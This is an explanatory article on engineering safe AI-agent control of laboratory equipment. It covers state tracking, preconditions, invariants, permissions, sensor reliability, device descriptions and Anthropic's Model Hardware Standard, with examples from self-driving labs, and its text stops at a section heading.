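# How AI agents can operate physical equipment safely: modelling state, permitted actions and invariants

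## Why a valid command can still be dangerous

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. A program sends commands to the equipment, which includes robot arms, pumps, heaters and measuring instruments. One machine in the Hein Lab, a self-driving chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, doses powder into vials behind a glass door that software opens and closes. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that this door has broken more than once because a programmer left the command `open_door()` out of a script.

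Every line left in the shortened script was valid, because it named a real device and a command that the device accepts. The arm moved toward the next position in the script, which was on the far side of the glass. It is just as easy to forget the line in the same routine that makes the arm collect the filled vial. Without that line, the arm crashes one cycle later, when it brings a new vial and the old one is still in the way.

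*Safe-SDL* (February 2026), which proposes a safety framework for such laboratories, calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap": a command can be correct as language or code while its physical consequences are dangerous. The paper traces the gap to language models' reliance on statistical patterns in text, without a causal understanding of physical processes. That is probably part of the cause, but a person wrote the Hein Lab script and presumably knew that an arm cannot pass through glass. A computer's default checks on a command (whether it parses, whether the device exists, whether the number is in range) do not involve the door, whoever wrote the command. A better-informed author will forget the line less often, but these checks will still miss the omission when it happens.

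### How language models came to send commands

The software that chooses experiments does not have to be a language model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a platform that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials glow more brightly. Scientists fixed the starting materials and the goal, and an algorithm varied the proportions, the temperature and the reaction time. At worst, such an algorithm can request a bad combination of values within ranges that chemists set beforehand.

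An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and sends commands towards equipment. Today's agents are usually built on language models, which can write programs. Engineers at the Hein Lab had already wrapped each device in simple Python commands so that students with no hardware experience could automate their work. An agent can use the same commands and combine them in sequences that nobody planned.

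Some laboratories put other software between the model and the machines. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint that Nature's *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists* dates to 5 February, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design 29,527 different reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them over six months. GPT-5 filled in a description of each plate of samples, and other software checked that the description was well formed and physically executable before turning it into instrument commands. Even so, GPT-5 once included so many reagents that it set the amount of water to a negative number, an OpenAI researcher told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*). Technicians noticed and ran the mixtures at a slightly larger volume.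 The error was harmless, but it suggests that the automatic check missed something, since people caught it.

By late 2026, agents were working more directly with laboratory hardware. Anthropic opened a preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August, going by the date of Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). The standard is a common format through which agents send instruments commands to read or change a value. In October, Google Research (2026) published its own building blocks for autonomous wet laboratories. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes Google's agents designing molecules, running them on a liquid-handling robot, reading the results and revising the plan, while scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot. In November, *Nature* published work on AutoDNA, the DNA laboratory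 described in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). People there only restock reagents and service the hardware, if Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) is correct.

### What is different about a physical action

A programmer can usually restore a copy or repeat a failed step, though some software mistakes, such as publishing a secret, are permanent. In a laboratory, there is no copy of the sample, and repeating a step is risky. Suppose a pump delivers 5 ml but the network drops its reply. If the agent sends the command again, the vessel receives 10 ml in total. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark that includes a simulated biology laboratory, requires the model to obtain fresh evidence about the state after an uncertain or partial result before it tries again.

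Physical actions also take time, and *Safe-SDL* points out that conditions can drift between the moment software issues a command and the moment the equipment finishes it. Smith and colleagues meant their reactions to incubate for 20 hours, but the actual time could vary when the laboratory was busy. For a glowing protein, that variation is a nuisance in the data, but a mixture that gives off heat will keep reacting while an agent works out its next step, and the same delay could start a fire.

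A command that passes a device's own checks can also be dangerous when devices share a space. The Hein Lab's hotplate has a temperature limit in its firmware, the software built into the device, and a robot arm may likewise reject coordinates that would drive it into the ground. Neither limit covers interactions between machines. For example, Wattoo and colleagues note that an arm's firmware may not prevent a collision with a second arm. Many agents can also issue several commands at once. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that parallel calls may have unpredictable consequences on real instruments, and recommends guards that mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands to it.

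The last difference, perhaps the hardest to engineer away, is that a program can usually read its own variables exactly but can detect the state of a lab bench only through sensors, and the sensor that matters is often missing. In one trial at a mock-up of the Hein Lab, a script omitted the command to pick up a vial. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera was pointed at it, so the arm carried out the rest of the experiment without the vial. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures like this, along with contamination and sample mix-ups, among the persistent problems of biological experiments.

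Having people on call does not entirely solve this. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials overnight, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work and alerts a sleeping graduate student. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the student logs in from bed and looks through the laboratory's cameras. The student therefore also depends on what those cameras cover.

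### The basic terms, and an example bench

The dosing device with the glass door is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose that its powder decomposes when hot.

The *state* is the set of facts that determine what an action will do, such as whether the door is open, how much powder is left and whether a vial is inside. *Safe-SDL* also includes temperatures, pressures, positions, the stock and location of materials, the surroundings, and how far the procedure has got. The *state estimate* is the control software's version of these facts, which can be wrong.

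An *action* is something the agent can make the equipment do, such as opening the door, moving the arm inside or dosing powder. A *precondition* is what must be true before an action may start. For example, the door must be open before the arm enters. An *effect* is what the action changes. A dose of 8 mg makes the vial 8 mg heavier and leaves the device with 8 mg less to dispense. Some authors, including Wattoo and colleagues, use "postcondition" for the result that should hold afterwards.

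An *invariant* is a condition that must always hold, whatever actions the agent takes. For example, "the powder is never above 80 °C" applies both while the powder is in the device and after the arm has moved it elsewhere. A *permission* lets a given agent take a given action within stated limits and for a stated time, such as "this agent may dose up to 10 mg today."

A little notation keeps these apart. Let *s* be the state, *a* an action with its settings, *g* an agent and *t* the time.

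- pre(*a*, *s*) is true or false: may this action start in this state?
- eff(*a*, *s*) is the state to expect afterwards.
- inv(*s*) is true or false, and contains no action at all.
- perm(*g*, *a*, *t*) is true or false, and depends on who is asking.

Because inv(*s*) does not depend on *a*, an invariant can fail when nobody has sent a command, for instance when a heater sticks on. It also has to hold in the states the equipment passes through between *s* and eff(*a*, *s*), so checking only those two states is not enough. An agent can often fix a failed precondition with another action, such as opening the door, but it cannot gain a missing permission by rearranging the bench. A 12 mg dose might be safe but outside the grant, and an 8 mg dose within the grant will spill if there is no vial underneath.

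Permissions can also change while the equipment stays the same. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes language-model agents that prepared the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that images surfaces at the scale of atoms. At first the agents had to ask a person before acting. Later the researchers let them work more freely, and two runs produced a usable tip with no human help after the opening instruction. The microscope could do the same things to its tip under both arrangements.

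The other machines in the running example make up an imaginary bench, loosely modelled on the one at the Hein Lab. A robot arm carries a 20 ml glass vessel to the dosing device for its powder and then to a heater, where one pump adds solvent and another adds a reagent. An incubator next to them keeps living cells warm for several days, and the finished product is tested on those cells. Each device accepts at least one valid command that can do harm.

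| Device | Part of its state | Valid command | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Position; whether the gripper holds the vessel | Move into the dosing device | The door is closed |
| Dosing device | Door open or closed; powder left | Dose 10 mg | No vessel stands inside |
| Heater | Present temperature; target temperature | Heat to 80 °C | The heater overshoots its target |
| Two pumps | Volume delivered by each | Deliver 15 ml | Both pumps receive the command, and 30 ml goes into a 20 ml vessel |
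| Incubator | Temperature; contents; time since loading | Switch off | Living cells are inside |

The incubator example shows that stopping is not always safe, contrary to a common assumption. In the pump example, liquid spills onto the floor even though each pump stays within its own limit.

Some recent systems are designed to distinguish valid commands from safe ones. *LabEvolver* (2026) puts a gate between the agent and the equipment. The gate allows an action only if the call is well formed, fits the current progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible in the present state. A request to take the pH meter may be well formed, but the gate blocks it if the arm is still holding a test tube.

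### Knowing, holding and enforcing

Saying that a laboratory has a rule about the door could mean that the agent knows the rule, that separate software contains it, or that something enforces it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

An agent knows something, roughly, if the information is in its training or its instructions and it uses that information when it chooses an action. This can fail in ordinary ways. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* acknowledges that when samples foamed during a protein test at Genentech, researchers had to guide Anthropic's model Claude to recognise that the errors were physical failures and not software bugs. Better descriptions of the equipment should help, and the standard supplies each agent with a file that includes the device's safety limits. But the file only provides information, and the programmer at the Hein Lab was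 presumably well informed too. Evidence about what an agent knows is also the easier kind to collect. *LabGuard* (2026) observes that researchers studying the safety of such agents typically ask a model to judge an instruction or a plan before anything runs.

For a rule to hold, separate software has to store it outside the model, along with the facts it refers to. Google's prototype does this with a digital twin, a computer model of the bench that is kept up to date by sensor data and action records. According to 张, the twin tracks the position of the arm, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the stock of pipette tips. This kind of record survives a long session or a change of model, while an agent's own memory may not. But a twin that only feeds a display would show the arm approaching the closed door without stopping it. Google's software also checks for collisions, tips that would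 draw up air and mismatched containers before it sends a command to the robot.

Enforcing a limit means preventing any action that would break it. The hotplate's firmware limit does this whether or not the agent knows about it. An interlock, a mechanism separate from the planning software that blocks or stops an action when a condition is not met, does the same for a door or a pump. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* advises, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries," and puts the guards in the tools that the agent calls. That seems right, but an agent that doesn't understand the limits will experiment poorly. If it can't interpret a refusal, it may just try again. *LabEvolver* therefore returns a record of the violation, which the agent can use to replan.

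A safety rule written for people has to be made more specific before equipment can enforce it. *LabGuard* starts from a written laboratory rule against mixing other substances with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. Software can test a narrower condition, that the destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance. This test requires a list of incompatible substances and information about what is in the container.

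A guard that keeps the arm out while the glass door is closed also depends on a stored value. If someone has pushed the door shut by hand since the last reading, the stored value is still "open", so the precondition passes and the arm hits the glass.

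## Knowing the current state of equipment and materials

Every check on a precondition or an invariant relies on a stored record of the state of equipment and materials, so even a careful rule is of little use when that record is wrong.

### What the record has to hold

On the example bench, the record needs at least these kinds of entry.

| Kind of fact | Example entry | Why a check needs it |
|---|---|---|
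| Device status | The heater is on, with a target of 80 °C | The vessel will keep getting hotter |
| Position and grip | The arm is inside the dosing device and holds vessel 7 | Without a vessel, the powder spills |
| Contents and history of a vessel | Vessel 7 holds 12 ml and has never been above 62 °C | The vessel has room for 8 ml more, and the powder should be intact |
| Consumables | 140 ml of solvent and 31 clean vessels remain | The run could stop halfway |
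| Operations under way | The cells have had 40 of their 72 hours in the incubator | Switching the incubator off would kill them |
| People nearby | One person is within reach of the arm | The arm may have to slow down or stop |
| Faults | Pump 2 has not answered since 14:05 | Nobody knows how much it delivered |

History is the easiest part of the state to leave out. A vessel that overheated an hour ago weighs about the same as before and may look the same, even though the powder in it has decomposed.

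*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a central laboratory record. When a pump starts, its entry changes from "available" with a flow rate of zero to "in use" with a positive flow rate. The balance's entry gives its reading and whether the reading has settled. All the entries in the example describe devices, so a program would need to get the contents of a vial from another source.

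### Commanded, sensed and inferred values

Suppose a pump receives a command to deliver 5 ml of water, and a balance under the vessel then shows 4.8 g more than before. The 5 ml is a *commanded* value, which records only the instruction. The 4.8 g is a *sensed* value. The volume in the vessel, about 4.8 ml, is an *inferred* value, calculated from the mass and the density of water. If the liquid were ethanol, which weighs about 0.79 g per ml, the same 4.8 g would mean 6.1 ml.

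The record should keep all three numbers. If the software overwrites the 5 with 4.8, it loses the difference, which may be the first sign of a leak or of a bubble in the tubing.

It isn't always obvious which values are inferred. The robot in *RoboCulture* (2025), which automates cell culture, can compute the position of the end of its arm from its joints, but it doesn't directly measure the position of the pipette tip, which has to enter a narrow well. Inferences also fail when the assumptions behind them are false. The height of a liquid gives its volume if the shape of the vessel is known, but not if there is foam on top, as there was in the Genentech test.

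Many instruments give software little information about their state. Yang and colleagues note that some incubators report remotely only through an alarm contact, so the absence of an alarm shows only that the temperature is somewhere in the permitted range. Other instruments have no output for software. *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments* (2026) lists hot plates, syringe pumps and centrifuges among the tools that show their state on dials, lights or gauges meant for people to read. Unless a camera captures these displays, the record contains only the commanded values.

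### When a reading is too old

Each entry therefore needs a source. It also needs a time and an estimate of its error, because these determine how long anyone can rely on it. Suppose a thermometer read 70 °C, accurate to within 1 °C, and the heater can raise the temperature by at most 0.5 °C per second. After τ seconds, the powder could be as hot as 70 + 1 + 0.5τ. The limit for the powder is 80 °C, so after 18 seconds the reading can no longer rule out a breach. In general, for a reading *v* with error *e*, a limit *L* and a fastest possible change *r*, the reading is good for

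(*L* − *v* − *e*) / *r*

seconds. At 78 °C this comes to only 2 seconds. A fixed rule such as "discard readings older than 10 seconds" would be too strict at 70 °C and too loose at 78 °C.

The glass door has no useful *r*, since a person can push it shut in a moment. Software can rely on an earlier reading of the door only while nobody can reach it, for instance when the door is inside a locked enclosure. Otherwise the software must check the door again just before the arm moves, and ideally a sensor should be able to stop the arm while it is moving.

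An agent should measure a reading's age from when the sensor takes it, not from when the result arrives. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026), in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, use a webcam to check how people have loaded a pipetting robot. In their laboratory, the result reached the user a median of 4.24 seconds after the camera captured the frame. That delay is fine for a setup that takes several minutes, but would be far too long for keeping a robot arm away from someone's hand.

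A fresh reading can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues cite an incubator manual's instruction to wait at least two hours after the display reaches its target, because the temperature inside takes that long to settle. Sensors also drift, and manufacturers commonly recommend calibrating incubator sensors about once a year. An incubator with lapsed calibration may display 37 °C while the cells are at another temperature. Yang and colleagues' design therefore gives sensors a validity window and checks it before each step.

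The recorded state sometimes needs to be a range. If vessel 7 holds 12 ml and pump 2 sends no reply to a command to add 5 ml, the vessel now contains between 12 and 17 ml. A check on whether another 5 ml will fit in the 20 ml vessel should use 17 ml, and a check on whether 15 ml can be drawn off should use 12 ml. Both actions should be refused. If the record stored only one number, at least one of these checks would give the wrong result.

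### Counting tips and volumes

Liquid handlers are robots that move pipettes over a deck of plates and tubes. A typical plate has 96 small wells, so a single run can involve hundreds of transfers, which software has to track. *PyLabRobot* (Wierenga, Golas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used open-source package designed to let the same Python code control machines from different makers.

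Someone first declares what is on the deck and how much liquid each container holds, and the software updates this record as the robot works. When the robot picks up a tip, the software marks that place in the rack as empty and the pipette as loaded. When the robot draws up 50 µl, the software subtracts 50 µl from the source and adds it to the tip, and dispensing reverses this. The software can then refuse a command that conflicts with the record. UniteLabs' *Tips and Tip Tracking* describes a commercial package that raises an error if a program tries to draw up liquid without a tip. Software can use the same arithmetic to work out the mixture in each well from the transfers into it, as in robotools' *Composition Tracking*.

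All of these entries are inferred from commands. For example, the check before pipetting in Science Jubilee's *Source code for Pipette-checkpoint* reads a stored flag called `has_tip`. If the tip has fallen off, the flag is still true and the check passes. Small volume errors also accumulate. If every 100 µl transfer really takes 102 µl, then after nine transfers the source holds 18 µl less than the record shows. If the errors are random and independent, with a typical size of 2 µl, they partly cancel and the typical gap is 6 µl (2 × √9). Either way, a pipette may draw up air from a well that still contains liquid according to the record.

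More expensive machines detect some pipetting errors by monitoring the pressure in the pipette. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the low-cost Opentrons OT-2 lacks such monitoring and usually runs without feedback, so partial doses, bubbles and missing tips go unnoticed. According to Opentrons' documentation, a program on another model, the Flex, can measure the height of the liquid before drawing it up. The program can then use this measurement instead of an estimate built up over earlier steps, but measuring takes some time.

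A script's memory also disappears when the script ends. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that Google built partly for this reason. VERID extends PyLabRobot's trackers into a record on a server that outlasts any one program. It saves a full copy of the modelled state before, during and after each block of commands, and aligns these copies with video and a log, so an agent or a person can trace the history of a single well. In one test, communication failed while the robot was diluting the last of four dyes. The twin still had a record of the finished work on the other three, so the robot resumed from the point of failure instead of starting again.

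The same test also showed how a complete record can be wrong. One of the eight pipetting channels seemed faulty because its wells came out 28–47% paler than the others. The agent repeated the procedure with a different channel left out of an earlier mixing step, and that channel's wells came out paler instead. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with dye. This dye then washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended dose, so only the channel that had seemed faulty delivered the recorded amount.

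In another of their tests, a series of eleven dilutions was supposed to halve the concentration each time. For three of the four dyes, the steps divided it by only 1.4 to 1.5, mainly because dye stayed at the bottom of the wells. If that held for all eleven steps, the concentration calculated from the commands for the last well would be at least 20 times too low, even if every volume was correct, and only measuring the liquid could reveal the error.

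### Is there a vial in the gripper?

A measurement that contradicts the record can also be wrong. Nothing at the Hein Lab mock-up could detect the empty gripper, so suppose someone adds a camera. The arm picks up a vial successfully 98% of the time. The image software outputs "vial" in 95% of cases when the gripper holds a vial and in 10% of cases when it is empty. If the software outputs "no vial" after a pick, the probability that the gripper is empty is only about 27%. In 1,000 picks, the software would output "no vial" for about 49 grippers that hold a vial and 18 that are empty.

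Probably not. Out of 10,000 picks, 9,800 succeed and 200 fail. The software answers "no vial" for 5% of the successes, which is 490, and for 90% of the failures, which is 180. So 490 of the 670 "no vial" answers come with a vial in the gripper, or about 73%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

P(held | "no vial") = (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.73

Failed picks are so rare that most "no vial" answers are mistakes, even though the answers in general are much more reliable than a coin toss. If a second, independent picture also gives "no vial", the 490 mistaken answers shrink to 24.5 and the 180 correct ones to 162, so the chance that the gripper holds a vial falls to about 13%.

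What the arm should do depends on how much time each mistake would waste. Looking again is worthwhile when it is quick and the result could change the decision. Suppose that carrying on with an empty gripper wastes 100 minutes, that going back for a vial while already holding one causes a crash that also wastes 100 minutes, and that another picture takes one minute. After one "no vial" result, carrying on wastes 27 minutes on average and going back wastes 73. Taking another picture and then choosing the better option reduces the average loss to about 7 minutes, including the minute for the picture. After a first result of "vial", the chance of an empty gripper is only 0.2%, so carrying on wastes about 0.2 minutes on average, less than the minute a second picture would take.

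This assumes that the second picture is independent of the first, which is often false. A reflection that hides the vial once will hide it again if nothing has moved. Suppose the second picture repeats the first answer half the time and is independent otherwise. Then two "no vial" answers leave a 60% chance that the gripper holds a vial, instead of 13%. If every later picture repeats the first answer, the chance stays at 73% however many pictures the camera takes.

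In Qiu and colleagues' webcam tests, software viewing an aluminium block from one camera position misidentified it in all 25 frames under one lighting condition and identified it correctly in all 25 under the other. Someone who treated the first 25 frames as independent would have been almost certain of a wrong answer. A different kind of evidence is more useful than another frame. The arm could turn the vial out of the glare or put it on a balance, or the software could read how far the gripper's fingers have closed.

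### Where to keep the record

The simplest way to store equipment state is as a list of device records, like the one in Yang and colleagues' paper. An agent can use it to check quickly whether a pump is free, but the list contains little information about how its entries relate to each other.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things: vessel 7 *contains* the powder, the powder *decomposes above* 80 °C, vessel 7 *stands on* the heater. By following these links, a program can work out that the heater must stay below 80 °C, even though the heater's own record doesn't include that limit. In *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar*, Rihm, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a graph that covers the experiment, the people and robots running it, and the building with its utilities and stock. They complain that laboratories now keep these facts in separate systems, such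 as sample databases, electronic notebooks and building controls. Connecting them could matter for safety, because a fume hood that is off for maintenance changes which reactions are acceptable, but someone has to keep every link up to date.

A digital twin adds a model of how the state changes. VERID holds a tree of objects, in which a well belongs to a plate and can be blocked by a lid, and rules for what happens to them. It can try out commands on a copy of the current state. This makes a digital twin the most useful of the three formats for an agent. It is probably also the most work to build, because it needs an accurate shape for every container. The formats also overlap. Rihm and colleagues, for example, use their graph to connect digital twins. An entry can be wrong in any of the formats, so the bench needs checking too.

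### After someone has moved something

Yang and colleagues store a desired state and an observed state for each instrument, along with logic for reconciling the two. They took the idea of a desired state from cloud computing, where software compares the servers someone asked for with the servers that exist, and starts or stops servers until they match. In a laboratory, this method can correct a valve that is open when it should be closed, but it can't restore a used reagent. In that case, the record has to change to match what is actually in the laboratory.

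Changes made by hand are harder to reconcile with the recorded state because no command marks them. According to Opentrons' manual *Atomic Liquid Handling*, which covers an older version of its software, users who swap tip racks during a run must reset the tip count with a command. Forgetting to do so merely causes an inconvenient error about missing tips even though the rack is full, but resetting the count without swapping the racks sends the pipette to collect tips that aren't there. VERID continuously updates its digital twin from the hardware, but none of Delley and colleagues' three case studies involves a plate that a person has moved unexpectedly.

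Qiu and colleagues' software checks the deck of an Opentrons Flex after a person has loaded it and before the run starts. It divides a webcam's view of the deck into 14 regions, identifies what is in each, and compares the result with the layout the procedure expects. It then marks each item as correct, missing, misplaced or not part of the procedure. In 29 frames of a finished deck, 95.1% of the 348 identifications that required an exact match were right. In 15 of the 17 errors, the software confused two similar aluminium blocks.

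The system cannot detect volumes or single missing tips, and it cannot stop a run, so someone has to read the warning. Qiu and colleagues tested it mainly on correctly loaded decks, and they leave recording genuine mistakes and measuring how many it catches to future work. The 95.1% figure therefore measures how often the system recognises correct labware, not how often it would catch a wrong plate.

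Some mistakes are hard to see even in a clear photograph. Tecan, another maker of liquid handlers, sells a checker that compares a photograph of the loaded deck with a stored one. According to its manual, as cited by Qiu and colleagues, the checker cannot flag a plate turned by 180 degrees. On a turned 96-well plate, the sample recorded in the first well is actually in the last one, and every other recorded position is wrong too.

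Once someone has opened the enclosure, the cautious policy is to treat every entry a person could have changed as unknown and to measure again before the arm moves. This is tedious in a laboratory where people come and go all day. A door switch and a barcode on each plate would make it less tedious, though a barcode identifies the plate, not its contents.

### Glassware, people and fire

Clear glassware is hard for cameras to detect because it mostly shows what is behind it, and its reflections shift when the light moves. General AI models have still become fairly good at detecting it. *From Sensing to Reasoning*, which tested models from the Llama and GPT families among others, found that the GPT models detected transparent vessels accurately. But no model exceeded 80% overall once the tasks included procedural rules and safety constraints. Newer models would presumably do better, but the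 result suggests that detecting a flask is easier than working out whether it should be there.

When a laboratory tracks its current state, mistakes about people matter most. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for a laboratory at the University of Liverpool where three mobile robots work in the same space as chemists. Depth cameras locate each person, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then checks whether the person is wearing a lab coat and is upright. Infrared cameras watch chosen spots such as hotplates. If someone has collapsed or a spot gets too hot, the software uses the model to choose where on a map the robots should go, sends them there and messages other staff. The map shows people as anonymous pawns, and in normal operation the system stores no raw images. When several alarms coincide, the system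 prioritises fire, then medical emergencies, then missing coats.

The system spotted 88% of possible hazards and made acceptable decisions in 95% of cases. The preprint, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues' *Chemist Eye* (2025), had reported that it spotted 97% of possible hazards. Both versions of the paper tested the system in simulation with data recorded in the real laboratory, so that nobody was at risk.

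The preprint's detailed results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When the researchers asked one small model whether the person was wearing a lab coat, yes or no, it was right 74% of the time. When they asked it three questions in a row and searched the answers for words such as "white" and "coat", it was right 97.5% of the time. The best result for telling upright people from those lying, sitting or crawling was 97%, at 6.7 seconds per judgement, or about 540 judgements an hour. If a system working at that speed were wrong 3% of the time about people who are fine, it would raise around 16 false alarms an hour for each person in view. Many of these would probably come in runs with the same cause, but staff would still soon stop paying attention.

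The models were poor at choosing where to send the robots. Without a list of possible positions, they gave acceptable answers in 2 to 6 of 10 trials, and they sometimes placed a robot close to the fire. When ordinary code removed every position near the hazard, the larger model succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 trials. The smaller one also did well with fires, but with accidents it succeeded in only 3 and 5 out of 10. Much of the safety evidently came from the filter, which is a few lines of geometry and needs an accurate position for the hazard. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system but shows promise for alerting people.

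The fire alarm in these tests went off at 55 °C, which an ordinary hotplate could reach safely. On the example bench, where the heater's normal target is 80 °C, that setting would raise an alarm in every run. A higher threshold would stop the false alarms but would also miss a heater stuck on at 80 °C. The software has to compare the camera's reading with the operations under way to distinguish a normal heating step from a heater that is still at 80 °C an hour after the step should have ended.

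## Describing devices and the actions they offer

A perfect state record would show that the incubator is at 37 °C, but an agent also needs to know which temperatures it can request, and in what unit. It gets this from a device description, a machine-readable file that covers the values a device reports, the settings it accepts and the limits on them. A short one for the example incubator might look like this:

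```
device: incubator-1
read:
  temperature:         unit °C, error 0.3
  door:                open or closed
write:
  target_temperature:  unit °C, minimum 30, maximum 45, enforced by driver
  power:               on or off
limits:
  over_temperature:    heater cuts out at 50 °C, enforced by thermostat
notes:
  After the display reaches the target, wait two hours before loading cells.
  Do not switch off while cells are inside.
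```

The words "enforced by" matter most for safety. The driver, the software that turns a general command into signals for the incubator, rejects a target of 48 °C. The thermostat is a separate part of the incubator, so it still works if the driver crashes. Nothing enforces the notes, so an agent could read the last line and still send `power: off`.

The range reflects the machine's limits and doesn't account for what is inside it. The driver accepts a target of 45 °C, but human cells grow at about 37 °C and would soon die at that temperature.

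*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol between agents and instruments that so far exists only as a design. Its sample description, for an X-ray machine that studies powders, gives a range of 5 to 120 degrees for the starting angle and a maximum power of 2.2 kW. It also lists interlocks on the shutter and the door, and marks the scan as reversible. The incubator file has no such mark, although switching off the power overnight would affect the cells irreversibly.

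### When an entry is missing

Suppose the description of the reagent pump allows flow rates from 0 to 10 but leaves out the unit. An agent setting the flow to 10 ml per minute writes 10. If the pump works in ml per second, 15 ml of reagent arrives in 1.5 seconds instead of 90, and a reaction that gives off heat could boil over. The range check passes because it only compares numbers. The same kind of mistake on the incubator would probably do no harm, because the check would reject 98.6 (37 °C in Fahrenheit), which is far outside the incubator's range.

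Without the range, a misplaced decimal point could send the incubator a target of 370. The heater would then run until the thermostat cut it off at 50 °C, which would protect the incubator, but the cells would die.

Other facts are easy to leave out because they don't appear in any command. Anthropic gives the weight of a robot arm as an example. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second and its brakes apply a steady force of 40 newtons. Its stopping distance is *mv*²/2*F*, which is 5 cm if the moving part weighs 4 kg and 25 cm if it weighs 20 kg. An agent that assumed the lighter arm and left 10 cm of room would break the glass door, even though every speed and position it sent was in range.

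Centrifuges have a similar problem, because the force on a tube depends on the rotor's radius as well as its speed. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of Anthropic's preview by the software company noze, describes laboratory software from Tetsuwan Scientific that accepts an instruction such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes", finds a suitable centrifuge on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's parameters. At 15,000 rpm, the force is about 20,000 times gravity at a radius of 8 cm and 30,000 times at 12 cm. If the device description leaves out the radius, the software can set the requested speed and still break a tube rated for only 25,000 times gravity.

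### How the Model Hardware Standard works

In the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), each device has a driver that accepts read commands such as "get temperature" and write commands such as "set temperature". The driver also uses a common format that lets agents and other devices find the device over the network without a translation program for each pair.

Much of what a careful operator knows is not in any code, so the driver also contains tags, which state facts about the device in ordinary language. A biologist might add that the incubator door has to be pushed until it clicks. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that covers what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce.

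An agent can then control the device through the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's earlier format for connecting language models to software tools), by typing commands at a command line, or by writing code files that call the driver. Code files suit long runs and operations too fast for a model to reason through step by step.

A device description should also record whether the device is real or simulated, because the same code can drive either. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes an example, Amazon's Strands Robots library, to which Amazon is adding MHS. The library creates a simulated arm by default, and changing one argument makes the same agent code drive a real one, which is convenient for testing.

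Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. Virginie Ruetten's microscope rig there used to need seven programs from different vendors, started in a fixed order. According to noze, MHS replaced them with a "state dictionary", a list of named values in shared memory that any connected program can read. Adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days.

Arco Bast, another Janelia scientist, came up with the idea for the dictionary. He told Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, that scientists previously had to build a custom link between, say, a camera and a microscope stage, while under MHS each device connects once. Linking every pair of seven devices takes 21 links, but connecting each device to a shared format takes seven. Shared values could also make the rig safer if someone writes a check on the stage that uses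 readings from the camera.

### What is known about its limits

Anthropic has published much less about how MHS enforces limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a manufacturer that limits the speed or angles of a heavy arm in its MHS description. Such a limit could be a number that the driver compares with every command, or a sentence that the agent is supposed to follow. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how a sentence in a tag becomes a limit that the driver enforces.

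Strands Agents and MBF Bioscience, which makes microscope software, both state that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents operate within these by default. Their wording is nearly identical, so the two statements are probably not independent evidence. Neither explains who can change the default.

MBF Bioscience gives the most detail about a particular driver, the one for its ScanImage software. The driver validates a whole configuration before the microscope is ready to record and allows only a short list of settings to change during a run. An emergency stop reaches the hardware immediately instead of waiting behind other commands. The interface will not operate until someone has properly commissioned ScanImage.

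Validating the whole configuration can catch problems that separate range checks miss. For example, shrinking a laser scan to a tenth of its width and height at the same power makes the average intensity 100 times as high. A power that is harmless over a wide area could then be harmful, even with both the power and the scan size within range. MBF Bioscience does not specify whether its validation covers such combinations, and it is still testing the driver.

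The published evidence that MHS blocks unsafe actions comes from one small test of six deliberately induced faults at Carnegie Mellon University. When noze checked on 29 August 2026, there was no public specification, licence, written security model or tests for whether a driver conforms. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Anthropic had not announced a firm date for the open-source release or who will govern the standard. For now, outsiders cannot check whether an agent with access to the right computer could edit the limits.

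### Older equipment standards

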